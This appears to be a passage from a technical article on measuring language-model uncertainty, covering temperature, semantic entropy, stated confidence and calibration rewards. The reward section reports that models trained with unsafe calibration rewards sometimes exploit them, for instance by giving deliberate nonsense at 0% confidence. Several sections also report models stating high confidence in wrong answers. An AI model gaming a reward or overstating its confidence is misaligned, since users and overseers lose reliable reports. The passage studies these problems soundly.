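| 0.5 | 99.99% | 98.8% | 56% |
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 79% |
| 2 | 91% | 75% | 83% |
| 5 | 71% | 61% | 69% |

At a temperature of 1, all ten samples agree on both questions 32% of the time, and in those cases the check can't be used to distinguish the questions. At a temperature of 2, all ten agree on both only 2% of the time. At 5, the answers to both questions vary so much that random variation obscures most of the difference between them.

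Raising the temperature to 2 helps only because there are few samples. With a thousand samples, the gap between 99% and 90% would be obvious at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature doesn't help if two questions, again with a single alternative each, both have a top answer at 99.9% but only one of those answers is right. Both fall to 97% at a temperature of 2, and they remain identical at every other temperature.

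The number of alternatives also matters. If the top answer has 90% and ten others have 1% each, a temperature of 2 lowers the top answer to 49%, compared with 75% when a single alternative has the remaining 10%. The larger drop is helpful if many weak alternatives mean that the model is guessing, but harmful if they are different wordings of one answer that the grouping step failed to merge.

Raising the temperature can undo some of the narrowing from post-training. In the earlier example of typicality bias, training raised every probability to the third power, so sampling at a temperature of 3 would restore the original probabilities.

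Reward training changes the odds less regularly, but a higher temperature can still help. In the craftsmen example with a *β* of 0.02, training raised the probability of the model's first candidate from 55% to 99.5% on one group of questions and from 99% to over 99.99% on another. At a temperature of 2, the 99.5% falls to 93%, so ten samples show some disagreement about half the time instead of 5% of the time. Samples for the other group stay practically unanimous. A higher temperature can therefore show which group is doubtful, but not which 45 of its 100 answers are wrong, because the model gives the same probabilities on all 100 questions.

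### What temperature leaves unchanged

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* proves some limits on temperature when it acts on whole answers and the number of possible answers is finite. They follow from one identity:

$$\ln\frac{p_T(a)}{p_T(b)} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}$$

Temperature divides the log-odds between any two answers by the same number, so it never changes which answer is more likely, and an answer with zero probability stays at zero. The paper illustrates this with a model that chooses among six answers and a target distribution that favors both ends of the list. The middle row of the table adds the model's probabilities at a temperature of 1.5.

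| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 50% | 25% | 12% | 7% | 4% | 2% |
| Model at a temperature of 1.5 | 39% | 24% | 15% | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| Target | 30% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 25% | 30% |

The paper measures variety by an effective number of answers, which is 1 divided by the chance that two independent draws give the same answer. The target has 4.0 effective answers and the model has 3.0. Raising the temperature to about 1.5 brings the model to 4.0 as well, but its probabilities are still wrong, since it gives the sixth answer 5% instead of 30%.

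This limit is strict for majority voting. If the model gives York a higher probability than Hull, no temperature applied to whole answers will make Hull win the vote, except by chance in a small sample. For error detection, disagreement can be a useful warning even if the right answer never comes first. The theorem is about the order of answers to one question, whereas AUROC compares different questions.

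A more relevant limit for detection is that raising the temperature changes the probabilities of rare answers by the same rule whether they are right or wrong, though it may happen to raise the right ones more. Very rare answers also remain unlikely to be sampled. If Hull still has a probability of only 1 in 10,000 at the higher temperature, a set of ten samples will include it at most 0.1% of the time.

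### Real temperature acts on tokens

Language models apply temperature to each token as they write, so raising it can change even the ranking of the answers. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the reply to the clockmaker question starts with "York" 40% of the time and "Kingston" 60% of the time. After "Kingston", the model continues to "Kingston upon Hull", the city's full name, 90% of the time and to "Kingston upon Thames" otherwise. It therefore answers Hull 54% of the time, York 40% and Kingston upon Thames 6%. At a temperature of 2, it answers York 45% of the time, Hull 41% and Kingston upon Thames 14%. Hull depends on two uncertain choices and York on only one, so the higher temperature makes York, the wrong answer, the most common.

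Mattei and Loureiro show that raising the temperature token by token can even lower the entropy of a model's output. For example, a model might answer "He came from" followed by one of 100 equally likely towns 90% of the time, and "I don't know" the other 10%. The entropy is 4.47 nats. Raising the temperature to 2 keeps the towns equally likely but makes "I don't know" 25% of the answers, so the entropy falls to 4.02 nats.

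High temperatures can also produce nonsense. At each step a model chooses from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, most of them unsuitable. Suppose one suitable token has 99% of the probability at a temperature of 1, and 10,000 unsuitable ones have one in a million each, or 1% together. The unsuitable tokens' combined share rises to 9% at a temperature of 1.2, 50% at 1.5 and 91% at 2. Models differ in how much probability they leave on such tokens, so the temperature at which the text breaks down varies.

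This kind of disagreement doesn't help find errors, because it also appears on questions the model knows well. Longer replies give it more chances to appear, so a score based on disagreement starts to reflect length. Developers can exclude the least likely tokens before sampling each one, but this may also exclude the start of a correct answer that the model rarely gives.

### One temperature fitted to known answers

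The best evidence that raising the temperature helps comes from studies that used an answer key to choose the temperature. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that a model trained with RLHF was poorly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this. Multiple-choice questions suit this method because each answer is a single letter from a short list, so temperature acts on whole answers and can't produce nonsense. The improvement was in calibration, which doesn't guarantee a better AUROC. On questions with only two options, applying the same temperature to every question can't change which answers look most doubtful, so AUROC stays exactly the same.

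In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) tested written answers from instruction-tuned Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The questions came from three sets, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD, the last of which supplies a passage containing the answer. For each model and set, they fitted one temperature on about 60,000 questions with known answers. They then sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 new questions and grouped the answers by meaning.

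The table gives the paper's results for Qwen, using the paper's temperature labels. The calibration error is for the vote share, and the AUROC is for semantic entropy.

| Temperature | Calibration error, TriviaQA | Calibration error, Natural Questions | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.165 | 0.319 | 0.834 | 0.749 |
| 1 | 0.308 | 0.487 | 0.766 | 0.693 |
| Fitted (1.80 and 2.41) | 0.080 | 0.155 | 0.853 | 0.769 |

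The fitted temperature gives the best results in every column, but the other two rows are hard to explain. A temperature of 0.5 makes an overconfident model's answers even more uniform, so it should do worse than a temperature of 1, yet it does better on both measures. If the rows are labeled correctly, results get worse as the temperature rises from 0.5 to 1, then become better than they were at 0.5 as it rises further to the fitted value.

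The most likely explanation is that the paper's labels for temperatures 0.5 and 1 are swapped. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the fitted temperature was 1.00 for five of the seven confidence scores tested, so the fitted results for those five should match the row labelled 1. For four of them, the calibration errors instead match the row labelled 0.5 to within 0.001. If the labels are switched back, Qwen's results improve steadily as the temperature rises, as one would expect.

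This correction makes the benefit of fitting the temperature look smaller. Compared with a temperature of 1, the fitted temperature would halve Qwen's calibration error on TriviaQA and Natural Questions but raise its AUROC by only 0.02. On SQuAD, AUROC rose more, from 0.666 to 0.780. Lowering the temperature to 0.5, as some studies of semantic entropy do, would lower AUROC on TriviaQA and Natural Questions by more than fitting raises it.

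Part of the gain may also come from a change in which answers counted as errors. Lamb and colleagues graded the model's most confident answer, which can change with the temperature. The answer the model gives by choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't depend on temperature. When they graded that answer instead, Qwen's gain on SQuAD was 0.054 rather than 0.114.

Lamb and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but there were exceptions. On Natural Questions, fitting lowered the AUROC of Mistral's vote share from 0.748 to 0.728. On SQuAD, where the models were already right about 95% of the time, it raised Mistral's calibration error from 0.081 to 0.104. (Both comparisons are with the row labelled 0.5, which is probably ordinary sampling.)

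No single temperature would have suited all three models. For the vote share, the fitted temperatures ranged from 1.09 for Mistral on SQuAD to 2.41 for Qwen on Natural Questions, and from 1.26 to 2.00 for Llama alone. A developer therefore needs to fit the temperature on questions that have known answers and resemble the ones users will ask. The models in this study wrote very short answers after seeing several examples, so there was little opportunity for a high temperature to cause errors.

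*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more flexible adjustment that predicts a separate temperature for every token. It did worse in Lamb and colleagues' tests on SQuAD, giving Qwen's semantic entropy an AUROC of only 0.579. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the extra flexibility was used to fit common words and punctuation, which far outnumber the words that carry the answer.

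### What happens without fitting

Other studies raise the temperature without using known correct answers to tune it. *Inv-Entropy* (2025), which proposes a different uncertainty score, reports that semantic entropy got better at detecting errors as the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.4. Some of that improvement comes only from starting at a very low temperature, where most samples repeat the most likely answer.

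In Liu's temperature sweep, the single-cluster rate fell from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 38% at 1.5, so much of the agreement remained. This would be expected if many answers were close to certain. An answer with a probability of 99.9% at a temperature of 1 still has 99% at 1.5, and ten samples will all give it about 90% of the time. The drop also doesn't show that the new disagreement was informative. That depends on whether the questions that stopped being unanimous were mostly ones the model got wrong, and some of the change may be in wording alone.

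Chat formatting may be part of the reason. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, found that the markers chat systems place around a user's message make replies to open-ended prompts more alike, even at high temperatures. Open-ended prompts have no single right answer, though, so this is indirect evidence about factual questions.

Survey questions let researchers compare the variety of a model's answers with that of real people's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* gave four small instruction-tuned models a description of a person and asked them to answer as that person would. It then divided the chance that two of a model's answers matched by the chance that two real respondents from the same group gave the same answer. A ratio of 1 means equal variety, and a higher ratio means the model's answers are too alike. At a temperature of 1,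 three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on three large surveys. The fourth was already close to 1, so a higher temperature would have made its answers too varied.

The right temperature can also depend on the task, so a developer can't correct a model's variety with one fixed setting. Qwen3.5-4B's survey answers were too uniform, with ratios of 1.6 to 2.0. But when the same model wrote programs at a temperature of 1, its solutions were slightly more varied than people's submissions, with a ratio of 0.84. That figure is less reliable because it covers only the 13.5% of the model's programs that were valid Python. Neither test measured how well disagreement identifies errors.

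### Steering samples towards different meanings

Temperature makes every unlikely token more likely, including tokens that change only the wording. Park and Cho, in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, instead push each new answer away from the meanings already sampled. They do this in four steps:

1. Draw the first answer in the usual way.
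2. While writing the next answer, use a small entailment model to judge how closely each possible continuation agrees in meaning with the earlier answers. The researchers trained this model further so that it could judge unfinished sentences.
3. Lower the score of continuations that agree with an earlier answer, then draw a token.
4. Group the finished answers by meaning and weight each one to correct for the steering.

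The adjusted score for a token *y<sub>t</sub>* is

$$\ln \tilde q(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \lambda \max_{s \in S} E(y_{\le t}, s)$$

where *S* is the set of earlier answers, *E* measures how far the unfinished answer and an earlier one entail each other, and *λ* sets the strength of the push. The weight of a finished answer is *p*/*q*, its probability under the model divided by its probability under steering.

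Suppose the model answers York with 99% probability and Hull with 1%, and the first sample is York. With a *λ* of 3 and an entailment score of 1 for another York and 0 for Hull, the next sample has a 17% chance of being Hull. Ten samples then include Hull 81% of the time, compared with 10% without steering. Simply counting the steered answers would exaggerate the model's uncertainty, so the first steered Hull gets a weight of 0.01/0.17, or about 0.06. It adds only a little to the entropy, but enough to separate this question from one on which the model has no real alternative.

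Park and Cho compared the methods using 16 samples per question. These are the AUROCs of semantic entropy for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B.

| Questions | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| AmbigQA | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Steering was clearly better than ordinary sampling on the first three sets, although scores varied by several hundredths between subsets of 200 questions. Doubling the temperature raised scores on CoQA but lowered them on TriviaQA and AmbigQA. The TriviaQA result fits with Lamb and colleagues' finding that the best-fitting temperature for the vote share was only 1.26 for a similar Llama model on that set. But Park and Cho reweighted the samples from every method towards the model's original probabilities, so unstable weights may explain some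 of the fall.

Park and Cho's high TruthfulQA scores are surprising, since semantic entropy did little better than chance on that benchmark in Liu's study and in *The Confidence Manifold*. Park and Cho counted an answer as right if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. A rambling answer is likely to fail that check and to vary between samples, so the high scores may partly reflect style. They are weak evidence that sampling can detect misconceptions.

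Steering has the same basic limit as temperature. If the model gives two questions the same answer probabilities but its top answer is right for only one, finding the rare alternatives more efficiently won't show which one. Steering is also slow because each answer depends on the ones before it, so the program can't generate them all at once.

### Which settings users can change

Mattei and Loureiro describe temperature as a setting that language models typically let users change, but some commercial providers restrict it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its developer interface accepted only the default temperature of 1. Anthropic's interface in 2025 limited Claude to temperatures between 0 and 1, and didn't allow changes during extended thinking, its long reasoning mode. Developers couldn't have used a fitted temperature of 1.8 or 2.4 on either. These limits vary between models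 and change with new releases.

Steered sampling is harder to set up because it has to change the token scores at every step based on the text so far. In practice, the developer has to be able to run the model directly.

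## Can a model say in words how unsure it is?

A developer who can't change the temperature can still add "Give your answer and the probability that it is correct" to the prompt. The model might reply "York, 70%". Researchers call such a number, or a phrase like "I think", verbalized confidence. Any user can ask for it, and it takes only one reply. But the model produces the number by predicting tokens, like the rest of its text, so the number may have little to do with the chance that the answer is right.

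### Two standards that can conflict

A model's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches the model's accuracy, and faithful if it matches how often the model gives that answer when sampled repeatedly. For example, a model that answers York in 70% of its samples is faithful if it states 70% confidence in York. The same stated confidence can be both calibrated and faithful if how often the model gives an answer matches how often that answer is right, as is usually the case in base models that answer directly. Otherwise the two standards conflict, as these invented figures show.

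| Questions | Samples with the top answer | Top answer right | Faithful statement | Calibrated statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known capitals | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Obscure craftsmen, after reward training | 100% | 55% | 100% | 55% |
| School mathematics, base model with chain of thought | 60% | 98% | 60% | 98% |

A faithful report is "certain" on the 45 craftsmen questions where the model always repeats a wrong town. A calibrated report is "55%" on all 100 questions, because the model can't tell which 45 are wrong. The user learns no more from the faithful report than from ten identical samples, but the calibrated report gives them a reason to check the answer.

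### Asking for a number in 2023

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared stated and sampled confidence in five chat models trained with human feedback. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ and all 817 from TruthfulQA. They measured sampled confidence in an answer as its share of ten sampled answers. For stated confidence, they asked the model to give one or more guesses and a probability for each in a single reply.

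The table shows their results with the prompt that asked for four guesses, averaged over the three sets. Selective accuracy (higher is better) is the accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage, from answering only the questions the model is most confident about to answering every one.

| Model | ECE, sampled | ECE, stated | Selective accuracy, sampled | Selective accuracy, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
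| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Claude 1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Claude 2 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than sampling for every model, but sampling was better for choosing which answers to trust from Claude 1 and Llama 2. For GPT-4, using stated confidence to make that choice raised the selective accuracy score from 0.46 to 0.62 on TruthfulQA, but changed it by less than 0.01 on the other two datasets.

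The TruthfulQA result matters because repeated sampling is worst at finding errors that are popular misconceptions. When Tian and colleagues had the models choose a phrase such as "likely" or "almost certain", both GPT models also chose less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on the other sets. Stated confidence may therefore contain some information that the spread of answers lacks, but the models may also have only reacted to the style of a trick question.

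Asking for several guesses improved calibration a lot, but chain-of-thought reasoning didn't help. GPT-4's calibration error on SciQ was 0.20 with one guess and 0.06 with four. Similarly, psychologists have found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

For the Claude models, the comparison was biased against sampling. Their default settings at the time limited each draw to the most likely tokens that together made up 70% of the probability. This makes repeated answers more alike, so the sampled score looks more overconfident.

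### How recent models do when asked

Newer models are still often overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) had models from six labs rate their confidence from 0 to 100. In its tests with buried evidence, 72% of the wrong answers had a rating of 80 or more, and only 9% had a rating below 50. Calibration varied by lab. When OpenAI's models gave ratings of 90 or more, those ratings averaged about 98, but the models were right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's models were close to calibrated in the ordinary tests and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

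*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It used the Brier score to grade frontier models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, and two models beat the human tester. Models generally did better when they were larger or reasoned for longer, but newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones. With 200 questions and one human baseline, small differences between models mean little.

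How certain a model says it is also depends on the form of answer requested. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested one model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, in 27% when it could decline to answer, and in 80% when it had to give a number on a scale where 5 meant certain. Tian and colleagues had found that numbers worked as well as words or better, so no format seems best for every model and prompt.

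### Do the words follow the samples?

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, gave faithfulness a definition that researchers can measure. For a reply with *n* claims, it is

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|\mathrm{dec}_i - \mathrm{conf}_i\bigr|$$

Here *dec* is how likely a claim sounds from the reply's wording alone, and *conf* is the share of 20 further samples that don't contradict the claim. A language model estimates both. If 14 of the 20 samples are compatible with York, *conf* is 0.7. "He was probably from York" then scores 1 if it sounds 70% likely, while an unhedged "He was from York" scores 0.7. If all 20 samples give York but the right answer is Hull, the unhedged statement still scores 1.

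A model that always sounds certain has an average score equal to its average *conf*, so output collapse alone would raise its score. To prevent this, Yona and colleagues sort replies into ten levels of *conf* and weight each level equally. A model that always sounds certain then scores about 0.5.

They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models on questions about obscure subjects and on questions people typed into Google. Without special instructions, every model scored between 0.52 and 0.57, because none of them hedged. Telling the models to hedge when unsure raised the best scores to 0.63 for GPT-4 and 0.70 for Gemini Ultra. Even then, the hedges were only weakly related to how much the samples disagreed.

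Yona and colleagues give two reasons for preferring faithfulness to calibration. First, a calibrated hedge can misrepresent the model's state. They imagine a model that has learned a falsehood from conspiracy channels and is very confident of it, so "I'm really not sure" would be calibrated but unfaithful. Second, a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones could be calibrated only by hedging them all equally, which would make the hedges useless.

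The argument about equal hedging also applies to faithfulness once the model gives the same answer every time. A faithful model would then sound certain about all 100 craftsmen, which is as uninformative as saying "55%" for each and more misleading. The thought experiment is a good reason to want faithfulness when studying what a model has learned, but calibration is more useful to someone who needs to know where Varley came from.

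*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. The models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without special instructions, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts for each dataset. In the paper's own method, a language model writes prompts that instruct the answering model to reflect on its confidence. This method improved faithfulness by up to 61%.

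The study also tested whether methods built to improve calibration make replies more faithful. Two of them lowered the faithfulness score from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. But temperature scaling raised it in half of the 16 tests, so improving calibration doesn't always harm faithfulness.

The researchers say they generated the 20 comparison replies with beam search instead of random sampling, which makes all of these scores less certain. If York has a probability of 99% and Hull 1%, beam search could return both, so counting its results doesn't estimate the answer distribution.

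### Training the number to follow the samples

Training improves faithfulness more than prompting does. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, describe a method based on metacognition, the ability to judge one's own thinking:

1. The model writes several replies to a question, with a confidence score for each sentence.
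2. A reply earns more reward if its scores are close to the model's agreement with itself across samples. Correct answers, calibration and the right format also earn reward.
3. The model predicts how faithful its scores are.
4. Among replies with above-average faithfulness, training gives more weight to those for which this prediction was accurate.

The extra weight is 1 + *Z*, where *Z* is 1 minus the squared error of the prediction. Suppose two replies both have a faithfulness of 0.8. If the model predicts 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other, the weights are 2 and 1.75.

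| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With metacognitive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

These scores are averages over ten datasets on a refined version of the faithfulness score, after training on 2,000 questions from one of the datasets. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with the MetaFaith prompts. The small models improved a lot without losing accuracy. It's less clear that the self-predictions caused the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning, since multiplying by 1 + *Z* also puts more weight on faithfulness overall.

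High faithfulness doesn't make a model's stated confidence a good guide to accuracy, because a number that closely follows the samples will also reproduce their errors. For Llama, the Brier score of the sampled confidence (lower is better) was 0.26 after training with metacognitive feedback and 0.20 after ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Paying for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models for calibration instead, with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between *q* and that result. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

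$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The remaining term, *p*², is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The craftsmen questions show both effects.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 55% | 0.30 |
| First candidate | 100% | 0.10 |
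| Second candidate | 45% | 0.20 |
| An answer that is certainly wrong | 0% | 0 |

The squared gap is the Brier score. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score alone would be a bad reward, because a nonsense answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect score. Other combinations can have the same flaw. If log loss replaces the Brier term, the first candidate at 55% has an expected reward of 0.55 − 0.69 = −0.14, which is lower than the near-zero reward for a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence.

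Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this. The Brier term is safe as long as its weight is no greater than the weight on correctness. With double the weight, an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, which is again less than the 0 earned by deliberate nonsense given with 0% confidence. They found that models trained with unsafe rewards sometimes exploit them on practical datasets.

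Under RLCR, a model still gets the highest reward by always giving the answer most likely to be correct. If that answer has a 55% chance of being correct, then at the optimum ten samples all give it, and each states 55% confidence. The stated confidence is calibrated, but it is unfaithful by Yona and colleagues' definition, which compares it with how consistently the model gives the same answer.

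Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with ordinary RLVR, starting from the 7-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5. They trained one pair of models on HotpotQA, whose questions each come with several paragraphs of text, and another pair on mathematics. All the confidence scores in the table are numbers the models stated.

| Test questions | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
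| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets, same models | RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets, same models | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The RLVR results are what you'd expect from a model that always states 100% confidence. At 63% accuracy, such a model would have an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.5. RLCR made the stated confidence informative with almost no loss of accuracy. This may have been easier than usual on HotpotQA, because the researchers had removed one or both relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, and a model can learn to lower its confidence when evidence is missing.

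The reward improved calibration much more than the prompt did. When the RLVR model was also prompted to analyze its uncertainty before giving a number, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 even without that analysis. In mathematics, however, a second model trained to predict the RLVR model's errors ranked answers better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.78.

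Lee and Lee (2026) later found a larger loss of accuracy. In *RL-ARC*, they trained three models on mathematics with each method. RLCR lowered ECE on mathematics for all three, for example from 0.32 to 0.16 for Qwen3-8B. Its accuracy was 0.6 and 2.0 percentage points below RLVR's for the two Qwen models, and 7.4 points below for a Llama model. This is consistent with the proof, which describes the best possible policy rather than what limited training achieves. On other subjects, RLCR's ECE was still 0.20 to 0.28. Lee and Lee's rival method, which also rates the reasoning separately, reduced both problems in their tests.

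### The same answer with different numbers

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) object in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* that stated confidence depends on the particular text of a reply. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RLCR and found that, even after a single fixed answer, the model gave substantial probability to several confidence values. Across samples that gave the same answer in different words, the stated confidence varied widely and didn't track how often the samples agreed. A user might therefore see "York, 90%" in one chat and "York, 50%" in the next.

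Damani and colleagues had reported the opposite. They kept an answer fixed, had the model write its analysis of the uncertainty several times, and found that the resulting confidence numbers usually differed little. Their test was easier because it repeated only the analysis, while Yu and colleagues also compared complete replies with different reasoning and wording. The two groups also used different models. Damani and colleagues did find that, on unfamiliar types of question, a model's confidence in contradictory answers often added up to more than 100%, as would happen if it stated 80% for York in one sample and 70% for Hull in another.

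The objection that a model's stated confidence doesn't track the agreement between its answers is weak for the craftsmen questions. When all ten answers to one of these questions are identical, they are right only 55% of the time, so a good confidence score should differ from the agreement. It is a real defect that the stated number varies randomly for the same answer, though averaging several replies can reduce this variation.

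Yu and colleagues also compared how well the scores rank answers. RLCR's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.68 to 0.70 across their three models, while a score based on semantic entropy had 0.74 to 0.79 for the same models before any of this training. Another method that trains stated confidence scored 0.76 to 0.80, so the results are evidence against RLCR in this setting more than against stated confidence in general. Yu and colleagues instead propose training the answer distribution itself.

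### Using both signals

Stated confidence did better in reasoning models. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* compared stated confidence with the vote share in three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions. It also tested the plain average of the vote share and the confidence stated for the winning answer.

Suppose two samples are "York, 90%" and "York, 80%". The vote share is 100% and the average stated confidence is 85%, so the combined score is 92.5%. If the samples are instead "York, 90%" and "Hull, 80%", each answer has a 50% vote share. The tie is broken at random, and the combined score is 70% if York is chosen and 65% if Hull is.

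| AUROC | Stated, 1 reply | Stated, 8 replies | Vote share, 8 replies | Combined, 2 replies | Combined, 8 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

The combined score from two replies did better than either signal alone from eight. Each reply contains a long chain of reasoning, so generating two instead of eight saves a lot of computation. The exact weighting hardly mattered, as long as both signals were included. Stated confidence also became a better signal when it was averaged over eight replies instead of taken from one, which suggests that single numbers contain noise that averaging removes.

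Some of the vote share's weakness may come from how the models were tested. Two of them ran at a temperature of 0.6, which makes samples more alike. But the third ran at 1, and on the largest mathematics set its vote share from two replies had an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.83 for its stated confidence. On law questions with eight replies, the vote share did better, scoring 0.67 compared with 0.59 for stated confidence.

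When all the samples for a question agree, its vote share is 100%, so the combined score ranks such questions by stated confidence alone. These questions most need a second signal, but a high AUROC over all questions doesn't guarantee that stated confidence can tell right answers from wrong ones among them. A developer can test this by checking whether the model stated lower confidence on the unanimous answers it got wrong than on those it got right.

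## Should an assistant show doubt by varying its answers or by stating it?

Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that the clockmaker came from Hull and 40% that he came from York, and that these odds are right. If 100 people ask, the assistant could answer Hull to about 60 of them and York to the rest, or it could tell all 100, "He probably came from Hull, but it may have been York." Both approaches reflect the same doubt, but the first reveals it only to someone who compares several of the answers.

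One argument for stating doubt is that users normally see only one answer. A user who gets the reply "York" can't tell that most other people got "Hull". Varying the answers also makes them less accurate. At these odds, 52% of varied answers are right, compared with 60% if the assistant always gives the more likely answer.

An honest hedge can also change what the user does. Suppose a museum is printing a label about Varley, a mistake would cost £100, and checking an archive costs £20. If the assistant never hedges and is right 90% of the time overall, the expected loss from not checking is £10, so the museum prints the label without checking. If the assistant says it is only 60% sure, the expected loss rises to £40, so the museum checks the archive first.

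A user could discover the doubt by asking again, since two samples at these odds differ 48% of the time. But the user would already have to be suspicious to do this. Asking again also stops working once reward training has raised the likelier answer's probability to 99.5%, because two samples then differ only 1% of the time.

The main argument for keeping variation is that it helps people other than the user reading a single answer. A developer can train or instruct a model to leave out hedges, but an auditor who samples the model repeatedly doesn't have to rely on what it writes about itself. Variation also helps users who compare answers, because if 100 users all get the same wrong answer, they will find no conflict to alert them.

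| Premise | Supports | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Users see only one answer | Stating | Observe how people use assistants |
| Hedges match the chance of error | Stating | Test them against known answers |
| Readers act sensibly on hedges | Stating | Experiments on people |
| Training can remove or distort hedges | Varying | Compare models before and after training |
| Samples still differ when the model is wrong | Varying | Sample answers to questions with known answers |
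| Varied errors cancel out or attract notice | Varying | Study groups of users |
| The signal is for the person asking | Stating | A choice of purpose |
| The signal is for auditors and the public | Varying | A choice of purpose |

The last two rows aren't empirical, and they conflict less than they seem to. A developer can show users the most likely answer and let auditors sample the same model at a temperature of 1. The two rows conflict mainly in training, because rewarding right answers can narrow the distribution until auditors find no disagreement between samples.

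That weakens the argument about auditing, but sampling can still expose a false claim of certainty. If a model's stated confidence is 95% but ten samples contain three different towns, the auditor knows the 95% is unreliable. Ten identical answers, however, would not show that the 95% is accurate.

### What readers make of a hedge

Stated doubt helps only if readers notice it and respond to it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 participants a model's answers with its usual explanations. Each participant rated how likely each of 40 answers was to be right. The researchers compared these ratings with the model's confidence, taken from its token probabilities.

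| Model | Questions | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, readers' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had a fairly good signal of their own errors but conveyed hardly any of it to readers. In a second experiment, 179 other people saw explanations that opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Their confidence fell with each step down in stated certainty. Longer explanations also raised their confidence but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a single sentence giving the answer and the level of certainty).

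Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, readers were better calibrated and better at spotting errors. Selecting ratings this way only simulates an assistant that hedges well, but the result suggests that a few words can convey much of the missing information about the model's uncertainty.

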